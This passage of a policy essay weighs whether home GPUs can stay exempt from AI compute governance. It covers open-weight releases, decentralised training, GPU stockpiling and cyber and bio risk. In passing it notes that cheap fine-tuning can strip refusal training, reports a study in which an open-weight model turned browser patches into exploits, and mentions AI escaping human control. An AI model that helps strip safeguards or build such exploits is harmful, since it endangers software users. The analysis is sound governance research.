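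Developers can slow the spread much more by withholding weights. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders of important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that Z.ai's open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but the case illustrates that withholding protects the exemption only until one capable developer publishes its weights.

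Some tasks also take more inference than a home computer can easily handle. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best one. Researchers call this inference scaling. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that it weakens training thresholds, because a developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each answer. In his hypothetical example, a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 with enough extra inference. The thresholds in the European AI Act and the revoked American order don't count inference.

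Inference scaling lets a smaller model do more, but it needs compute that households lack. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt to break into its simulated network. An RTX 5090 producing 130 tokens per second would need nine days to write that much, and the $4,000 PC in StorageReview's tests, reported by Voltgrid News, would need 58 days. These times are probably too long, because much of the total is presumably text the model reads, which computers process faster than text they write. Money is less of an obstacle. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives a cost of roughly $1,000 for each run of one demanding cybersecurity task with GLM-5.3.

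Barnett similarly argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, its dangerous uses may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. This would protect the exemption best against dangers that depend on running many copies at once. For example, a gaming card might run one fairly slow copy of a model that can do AI research, while a data centre could run thousands. The protection is weaker where one good answer is enough, or where the user can leave a computer running for a month.

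### Why a release is permanent

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that sell access can also watch for misuse and ban customers. Neither safeguard is reliable once the weights are public. The company no longer sees what people ask the model, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the refusal training.

Fine-tuning takes little compute because it starts from a finished model. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 long books, takes around 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. An RTX 5090 can do that much arithmetic in a little over two hours, and common methods avoid most of the memory problem by training only a small set of additional weights. The draft agreement's limit on further training is about 60,000 times the compute used in this example, so it could not prevent this kind of modification.

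No one can withdraw a model once its weights are published, because people who have downloaded them can keep and share them. The model may also become easier to run over time. A model that needs 18 gaming cards at release might need fewer once someone finds a better way to compress it, and only one after a few generations of hardware.

Barnett argues that much of the problem exists even before a release. If a company trained a dangerous model, recognised the danger and deleted it, other governments would want proof, and Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over different chips and saves intermediate versions. Tamper-proof logs would not prove that every copy was gone, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The company could do this more easily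 than any outsider. No inspection can rule out a copy of about one terabyte on a few hard drives.

If only a small group had received the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but could not be sure that no one had made another copy. At a minimum, Barnett would have governments monitor the developer's inference from then on and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out. This could come too late if someone had already taken a copy.

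Training thresholds would not help at that point, because the training is over. Governments would have to find and monitor every machine that could run the model, including small clusters and possibly home computers. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that it would cost far less never to train such a model. By this argument, whether home computers can safely go unmonitored depends mainly on what happens in data centres.

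## Whether many exempt machines can be combined

Even if no home computer can train a dangerous model alone, many might be able to do it together. If so, the third condition for a safe exemption would fail. A single buyer could gather thousands of gaming cards in one building, or many owners could train one model together over the internet. The buyer's main problem is getting the cards without a government intervening. The owners already have the cards, but they have to train over slow connections.

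### One buyer with many gaming cards

IAPS simulated how many high-end gaming cards a Chinese organisation could stockpile by 2035, in three scenarios:

- **Baseline.** The buyer imports cards legally and tries not to provoke stricter export controls. IAPS considered this likely if the US largely succeeded in holding back Chinese chip-making and left its policy on gaming cards alone.
- **Massive investment.** The buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because the US would respond, and treated it as an upper bound.
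- **Improved enforcement.** The buyer can get fewer cards legally and has to smuggle the rest.

A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. When IAPS wrote, developers typically used tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs to train a leading model.

Gaming cards lose some of their three- to sixfold advantage in speed per dollar when used for large training runs. IAPS estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price, a gaming card would still do about three times as much training per dollar in 2025 and twice as much in 2035. Buyers would also have to deal with unsuitable drivers, awkwardly shaped cards and a lack of technical support. IAPS thought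 these problems were manageable with a lot of engineering.

IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, supply the compute it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, which was not yet out. The stockpile would not keep pace with the frontier, and would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

This is reassuring for export controls, which aim to preserve a lead, but less so for the consumer exemption, which depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. At half their top 8-bit speed, 100,000 RTX 5090s would perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit for a training run, in about 13 hours. The exemption would not cover a cluster that size, which would be far above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but there is a risk that nobody would notice the purchases.

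In *Part III* of a series on mechanisms for proving what AI chips are doing, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors to quickly detect any state or large company that used consumer chips on a large scale. The larger a buyer's share of the world's cards, the more obvious its purchases would be, and they doubt that enough cards exist anyway. They also observed that major companies were not taking advantage of the low price of gaming cards, for a mixture of legal and practical reasons.

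### Chinese demand since then

That last observation may be out of date. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost more than $5,000, up from $1,999 at launch. Hintze's *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke* reported a similar rise in Germany and an allegation that Chinese AI companies are hoarding the cards despite the US embargo. In October, Benchmark.pl's *GeForce RTX 5090 znika ze sklepów* (2026) described videos from a Chinese factory where workers take new RTX 5090s apart and rebuild them as AI accelerators.

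None of these reports gives a reliable count, and hoarding isn't the only possible reason for the higher prices. Kinghorn (2026), writing in PC Gamer, links rising prices in China to Nvidia's decision to move more of its production to AI chips.

At these prices, gaming cards are much less of a bargain. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Measured by 8-bit speed, an RTX 5090 at its launch price offered 3.3 times as much computing per dollar as an H100, but at $5,000 it offers only 1.3 times as much, assuming the H100's price hasn't changed. Chinese companies that still want the cards probably can't get enough of anything better. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports black-market prices of up to $1.1 million for banned Nvidia hardware, about double the original price.

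The largest reported orders are for the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can legally sell to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 3 million of these cards despite warnings that Nvidia could fill only 10 per cent of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia can fill at 1 per cent. At roughly $11,700 per card, the two reports imply deliveries of about 300,000 and 60,000 cards. The three companies tried to buy as many cards at once as IAPS had thought a stockpiler might gather in a decade, and the main obstacle was Nvidia's production.

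IAPS expected interest in gaming cards to depend largely on whether China could make enough chips of its own, which it can't yet do. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* considers a case in which China imports as many H200s, a data-centre chip newer than the H100, as US rules would allow. Those imports would add more than 2.5 times the processing power China is otherwise projected to have in 2026, including that of its own chips.

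These events partly support Aarne and Petrie, since the hardware press in several countries noticed and reported the bulk buying. But the reports don't show who bought the cards or where they are now, and an inspector would need to know both.

### Why training needs fast connections

Training a model across separate sites is already a serious option for large companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own distant data centres from communities that train models over the internet "with no centralised point of control". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an example of the first kind, a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Sites that large would be monitored anyway, so only the community projects matter for the consumer exemption.

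The simplest way to divide a training run is to give every machine a complete copy of the model. Each machine processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates a correction for every weight. The machines then average their corrections and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. In a data centre, the chips update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains.

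Data centres have special networks for this. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, or 0.0075 gigabytes. With the simple method, the time each exchange takes is roughly

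time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per correction ÷ upload speed

where the 2 covers sending and receiving. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32-bit corrections, one exchange would take about eight days. The model's training involved about 235,000 exchanges, so over home connections it would take more than 5,000 years.

Home computers are also unreliable. Synchronized machines must wait for the slowest, and one that drops out can halt the whole run. According to Avraham and colleagues, even Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

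### How to train with less communication

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The machines then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange and continue from the same new starting point. In the original experiments, machines could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut the traffic 500-fold. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, this would reduce 5,000 years of communication to about ten.

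Developers can also reduce how much data the machines send. They can round each change to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. Some methods let the machines keep computing while they send data.

The savings make training less efficient, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo makes training 1.5 times less compute-efficient. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need 1.5^4.4, or about six times, as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has trained a large model this way on that many machines.

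DiLoCo doesn't solve the memory problem either, since each participant still has to hold the whole model. At the 8 bytes per parameter that Schultheis and Alistarh needed, training a model with 72.7 billion parameters takes about 580 gigabytes of memory, but an RTX 5090 has 32.

The alternative is to divide the model, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This suits gaming cards, but the machines have to communicate for every batch. Avraham and colleagues compress these messages about a hundredfold. Large models are also easier to divide this way than small ones, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

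### What public projects have trained

Volunteers have trained small models on scattered consumer hardware for several years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one early run that took 22 days and would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight older data-centre GPUs. Later projects are much larger. The table compares four of them with the draft agreement's training limit.

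| Project | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Times short of 10^24 | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 17 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3.5 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.1 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 39 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

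*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, and software checked whether each contribution had improved the model. About 17 participants contributed at any one time, and at least 70 over the whole run. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold. With upload speeds of no more than 110 megabits per second, they spent only about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

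The resulting model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which took nearly twice as much compute to train. The comparison isn't controlled, because Covenant-72B had the benefit of newer training data. Still, slow connections don't seem to have ruined the model. INTELLECT-1, the earlier project with 10 billion parameters, scored only 32.7.

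Covenant-72B was trained on data-centre chips, though, not home computers. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so a single participant would exceed the draft agreement's cluster limit. INTELLECT-1 also ran on data-centre chips, using up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. Both runs are evidence of what small clusters of these chips can do over ordinary internet connections, but they provide little evidence about gaming PCs, which couldn't have held Covenant-72B in memory.

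The training of Pluralis-8B came much closer to using a network of home computers. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained the model from scratch, each holding a few of its layers. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. With the same computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a group of H100s in a data centre, and the model's error rate ended close to that of a conventionally trained copy. One RTX 5090 would have needed almost four years to do the same work.

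Even this run relied on more than ordinary households. The company behind it, Pluralis Research, provided some of the machines and decided which others could join. After testing slower connections, Avraham and colleagues required 200 megabits per second, more than three times the typical home upload speed. Training the small model took less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and at the same pace the network would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

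Further training of an existing model is easier to spread across many machines than training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go to generating answers for a program to score, which machines can do separately. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped train an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the weights. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports a method for adapting open-weight models on consumer GPUs over the internet. The method compresses the traffic between GPUs, and over slow links it trained more than 40 times as fast as an uncompressed method, with results at least as good. A network of home computers may therefore be useful to someone with a capable open-weight model long before it could train such a model from scratch.

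### How far such networks could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown 5-fold a year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

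Epoch AI doubts that they will, at least this decade, because it isn't clear where the computing power would come from. It doesn't expect bandwidth to be the limit soon, since better compression should let projects train much larger models. To estimate how many machines people might contribute, Epoch AI looked at two networks outside AI. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years.

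Folding@home is a better guide than Bitcoin to what households might contribute, because Bitcoin's figure reflects what miners spent in the hope of profit. But Folding@home probably overstates how much training volunteers could do, because protein simulation splits into jobs that a computer can finish alone, so a slow connection or small memory matters less than in training. Even with the sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines, a network as powerful as Folding@home would perform the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the draft agreement's limit.

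The growth may also have slowed. Covenant-72B, which its developers called the largest run of its kind in March 2026, used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience's 2025 run.

### Whether home computers could train a dangerous model together

Aarne and Petrie write that training very powerful models across a large number of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". They therefore think governments can concentrate on data centres and probably exempt consumer GPUs, provided governments make reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling and to keep these chips from being too useful for large-scale computing. Barnett, by contrast, lists distributed training among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse. Barnett writes that it could lead directly to a dangerous model and would make algorithmic progress harder to contain.

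The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Barnett is mainly concerned with small unmonitored clusters, which may contain data-centre chips, and INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B support that concern. Aarne and Petrie write about home computers, and they are probably right if "very powerful" means, as they intend, powerful compared with the best models of the time. A volunteer network has to grow fivefold every year to stay even 1,000 times behind the frontier, and the one large run made mostly on consumer GPUs was much further behind than that.

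But a model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today and that better methods cut that to a third each year. A network limited to the 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP of Pluralis-8B could then train the dangerous model after 3.3 years without adding machines, or sooner if it grew. Aarne and Petrie make their prediction in one sentence, without figures, and don't address this case.

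The uncertainty is greatest for ordinary homes, because the only large test used machines chosen for their good connections and had a company's support. The evidence is stronger for small clusters. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to address them.

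## Whether defences at the frontier make weaker models at home tolerable

The margins so far compare an exempt machine with a fixed level of danger, such as that of a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train. By that measure, nearly every exemption fails in time, because methods improve and capable models spread. But by the time a home computer can run a dangerous model, governments and large companies will probably have better ones, which they may be able to use to prevent the harm. If that works, a model's danger depends on how far it trails the frontier, which is the relative view of danger, and the exemption could last. The absolute view is that danger depends only on what the model can do.

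### Why the largest developers stay ahead

The relative view rests on a simple model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It links the money a developer spends to the quality of the result in two steps:

compute = f(money)

performance = g(compute)

Better hardware improves f, so a dollar buys more operations. Better methods improve g, so the same operations produce a better model. "Performance" here means a directly measurable quantity, such as an error rate. It is harder to predict from performance which real-world tasks a model can do, and new abilities may appear abruptly.

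When f and g improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they usually discover each new capability first. By the time an individual can afford that capability, the biggest spenders have moved well beyond it.

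The table applies this to two cases from earlier sections, an RTX 5090 running for two years and 100,000 H100s running for 90 days. It assumes that methods improve threefold a year and the hardware stays the same. Each entry is the compute needed to train an equally good model with today's methods.

| Years from now | RTX 5090 (FLOP) | 100,000 H100s (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 18,000 |
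| 2 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 18,000 |

After four years, the gaming card passes the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP. If danger begins at that level, the exemption has failed on the absolute view. On the relative view, it is as tolerable as before, because the ratio of frontier compute to home compute is the same.

The real ratio could move either way. Large developers have increased their spending faster than anyone else and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows if a field has a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up. Near a ceiling, a large developer's remaining advantage is that it can run many more copies of its model.

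Pilz and colleagues hope that the leaders will use their advantage for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They say that for this to work, attack must not be too much easier than defence, the lead must be large enough, and the law must let defenders act. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for instance, might require monitoring their private communications, which would bring back much of the surveillance that exempting home computers was supposed to avoid.

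### The case for exempting consumer cards anyway

Aarne and Petrie use the same reasoning to answer a common objection to compute governance, that better methods will make any threshold obsolete. They reply that the same methods usually improve the largest models too, and that whoever has the most compute can use those models to build countermeasures. An international scheme would therefore only have to govern the "ever-moving frontier", rather than permanently prevent everyone from obtaining a fixed capability.

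This is why they think consumer cards "can simply be exempted", subject to the limits on stockpiling and large-scale use described in the previous section. They accept that criminals could still fine-tune and run models on gaming cards, but they don't expect this to be a serious threat because they assume criminals won't have the weights of powerful models. Their proposal would enclose each data-centre AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip is doing or block forbidden uses, and this would help keep the weights from leaking.

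That assumption is false today for many powerful models, because their developers publish the weights. Aarne and Petrie's argument would be much stronger if developers kept frontier weights secret.

They would probably still exempt consumer cards if small amounts of compute turned out to be dangerous. Governments could not realistically recall the cards people already own, so restricting new ones would hardly hinder criminals. The world would instead have to rely on police and intelligence agencies with AI tools of their own. Unlike the first argument, this one defends the exemption on the ground that ending it would not work, so it would hold even if the exemption were unsafe.

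### The case that a lag only delays the harm

Scher and colleagues considered and rejected building defences as an alternative to halting AI development. They expect AI to produce some technologies that are cheap to attack with and infeasible to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. For such technologies, a lag of a year postpones the harm by a year but doesn't reduce it. They also warn that defences may come too late even in fields where defenders would eventually win. It may be possible to secure all critical computer systems one day, but AI will probably be able to attack them before it has secured them.

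They find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They support this with examples rather than an estimate, so a reader who doubts the examples has little reason to share their confidence. But one such technology is enough to make them right, because the relative view requires defenders to succeed against every catastrophic technology.

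Scher and colleagues are most worried about AI that escapes human control. Against such an AI, defenders would need a more powerful AI that they could trust. Pilz and colleagues agree that leading models would be hard to use for defence if they were hard to control.

The two sides also assume different policies. The relative view depends on frontier models continuing to improve. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop that, so the leaders would have no better models to defend with, while models on home computers could keep getting closer to the best existing ones. Pilz and colleagues note that during a long pause, the access effect would gradually let more people develop dangerous models. A government that wants to halt frontier AI therefore can't rely on the relative view to justify its consumer exemption. It also has to slow the access effect, which is the purpose of the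 draft agreement's restrictions on research.

The disagreement can be put as a subtraction:

period of exposure = time defenders need − lag

The time defenders need and the lag of home models are both measured from when a frontier model first has the dangerous ability. If defenders need six months and home models lag by nine, there is no exposure and the relative view is right. If defenders need two years, the exposure lasts 15 months. If no defence is possible, the exposure never ends, and the lag affects only when it begins.

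### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best test of the relative view so far, because Anthropic used the lag to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software under Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026.

The head start lasted less than five months, which is close to the general pattern of open-weight models trailing the frontier in cybersecurity by about four to seven months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime, then published the weights.

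Software flaws have been easier to find than to review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 8 October the company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software in about six months, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years.

The security firm VulnCheck has examined Anthropic's public record of these findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. It had added almost 12,000 findings since early September and only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had entered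 in its public ledger:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

These figures probably understate how fast the defenders are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's analysis, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own products, and the ledger leaves out the flaws they quietly fix there. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger may be missing some fixes.

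Many of the findings may also be unimportant. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports he assessed from Anthropic and confirmed six as minor. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws VulnCheck counted. The rest may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time.

The duplicates are more worrying. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. If friendly researchers keep rediscovering the same flaws, attackers with a similar model presumably can too.

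A fix protects people only once they install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. With a lag of four to seven months, that leaves one to four months to find a flaw, confirm it and write the fix. Defenders can do this for the most urgent flaws, but Anthropic's queue suggests they can't do it for all of them. Z.ai's two weeks were much too short for this work.

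A published fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox releases they tested, each within the 48-hour limit. It failed against Google's Chrome browser, although they spent about as much on the attempt. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. But their result means a better model for finding flaws isn't enough for defence, because the delay before users get the update depends on how companies release software.

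A single gaming card couldn't have run the model used in these attacks. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at 4 bits it takes 160 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of five RTX 5090s, with no room for the text the model is processing. A DGX Station could hold it easily, as could a cluster small enough for the draft agreement to exempt. Ament and colleagues instead paid commercial providers to run the model, and none of the providers' safeguards stopped them. For now, an attacker doesn't need exempt hardware, so monitoring home computers would not have prevented these attacks.

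That could change if providers became stricter. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic now sorts customers for its cybersecurity models into three tiers of access. Anyone who fails such checks has a reason to run an open-weight model privately. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these privately run models matter more for crime than the restricted frontier models do. Criminal operations consist of many tasks, and a private AI agent that helps with most of them could transform the business without being the best at any. The absolute view fits this kind of harm better, because a superior model helps the victim of a competent attack only if someone has used it to protect them.

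Lambert (2026) reconsidered his support for open-weight models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of serious disclosures that some people called "Black October". He thought the reports of overstretched security teams looked like "the system working", since more people were now fixing flaws, but he expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. A commentary in Lawfare shares the absolute view's forecast and advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and favours the relative view's remedy, which is to concentrate on securing computer systems.

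The evidence from 2026 fits Scher and colleagues' warning that defence can work but arrive late. Each flaw should leave software exposed only temporarily, and developers can check new software with the best available model before releasing it. Old software that nobody maintains will stay exposed for longer. This does not show whether the damage in the meantime would be catastrophic. So far, the public record contains many flaws but few known attacks that used them.

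### Biology

Biology is a harder case for the relative view because vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software update. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are also pessimistic about out-building attackers, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Both claims are judgements about the field rather than measurements.

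Tests of AI models can't settle this question, since nobody can safely test whether a novice with a model's help could carry out a real attack. Developers instead test parts of the task and act cautiously when the results are unclear. So Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model in mid-2025, without claiming to have shown that the model would substantially help novices.

If small open-weight models lagged in biology by the same 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured on general tests, a gaming card could have run a model of that standard by mid-2026. This extrapolation is rough, because small models store fewer facts than large ones and may lag further in a subject that depends on specialist knowledge. But the companies' safeguards would not carry over to such a model, because its users could remove them.

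OpenAI applied the relative view when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, the company fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as it could make it. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk level, and it added little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. The comparison with o3 is an absolute test because it depends on a fixed level of risk, while the comparison with other open-weight models is relative. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the danger can grow in small steps without any single release appearing to cause it.

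Some biological models also take very little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues give a figure of 10^20 FLOP for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An RTX 5090 could do that much arithmetic in about five and a half days. AlphaFold is a tool for research and medicine, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help people develop weapons. A training threshold of 10^22 FLOP would not cover a model of that size, and any plausible consumer exemption would leave people with enough compute to train one.

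The more promising defence, which doesn't depend on AI, is for governments to control the materials and equipment that someone with dangerous knowledge still needs. Pilz and colleagues point to limits on laboratory equipment and to DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, a home computer or a library.

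But screening protects only to the extent that suppliers do it. A 2024 US framework directed researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. At that time, no federal law required every supplier to screen. Many large companies did so voluntarily, but a determined buyer could look for one that didn't.

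In the subtraction above, defenders in biology therefore need time mostly to make such controls universal and to prepare for outbreaks, which takes years, while the lag is only a matter of months. A longer lag would help only if governments used it to close the gaps. Until they have, the absolute view is the safer basis for policy.

### Whether compute is the right measure

Both views assume that compute is a reasonable guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, disputed this in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that a measure of training compute doesn't capture. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds were short-sighted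 and likely to fail, and that governments, if they used thresholds at all, should adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended a more modest use of thresholds earlier that year. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy, but argued that regulators can measure it easily and estimate it before training begins. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do.

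The criticism still applies to the law two years later. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European threshold rests on three doubtful assumptions: that developers can reliably measure or report their compute, that the threshold separates high-risk models from others, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. No authority has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

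If compute is a poor guide to danger, as the critics argue, a home computer's lack of it is poor evidence of safety. AlphaFold is a good example of how much can be done with little compute. But counting the operations of home computers would be equally uninformative, so the critics' argument gives governments no reason to start monitoring them. It supports controls on materials and rules about the models themselves, such as tests before a developer publishes weights. Heim and Koessler's filter is easier to reconcile with an exemption, provided nobody treats the machines below its threshold as harmless. A filter is expected to miss some cases, so a regulator who relies on one needs another way to catch them.

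The choice between the two views also determines whether a threshold should rise or fall. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, and to review it periodically. This makes sense if the aim is to single out the leading models, and it would leave home computers even further below the threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the minimum size of cluster that governments monitor would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same capabilities under control. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall to a single RTX 5090 in about four years.

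## What can be done when the exemption stops being safe

If home computers became dangerous, governments could act on the models people download, the chips that go into data centres, or the research that makes training cheaper before turning to the most intrusive responses, such as monitoring the computers themselves.

### Better defences

The mildest response is to limit the damage a dangerous model can do. Governments can pay for faster software repairs, require DNA suppliers to screen orders, prepare for outbreaks and give the police AI tools. These measures raise the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. If better defences meant that a catastrophic model took ten times as much compute to train, the exemption would last about two years longer at a catch-up rate of 3× a year. But these measures don't stop a home computer from training or running a model, so they restore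 none of the conditions on which the exemption rests.

Building defences against catastrophic technologies costs mostly public money and requires almost nothing from computer owners. But Scher and colleagues expect at least one such technology to have no adequate defence, and if they are right, defences alone won't be enough. The defences are still worth building early, because they also work against attackers who rent a data centre or use no AI at all, and they work even if nobody knows who owns which chips.

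### Keeping dangerous weights private

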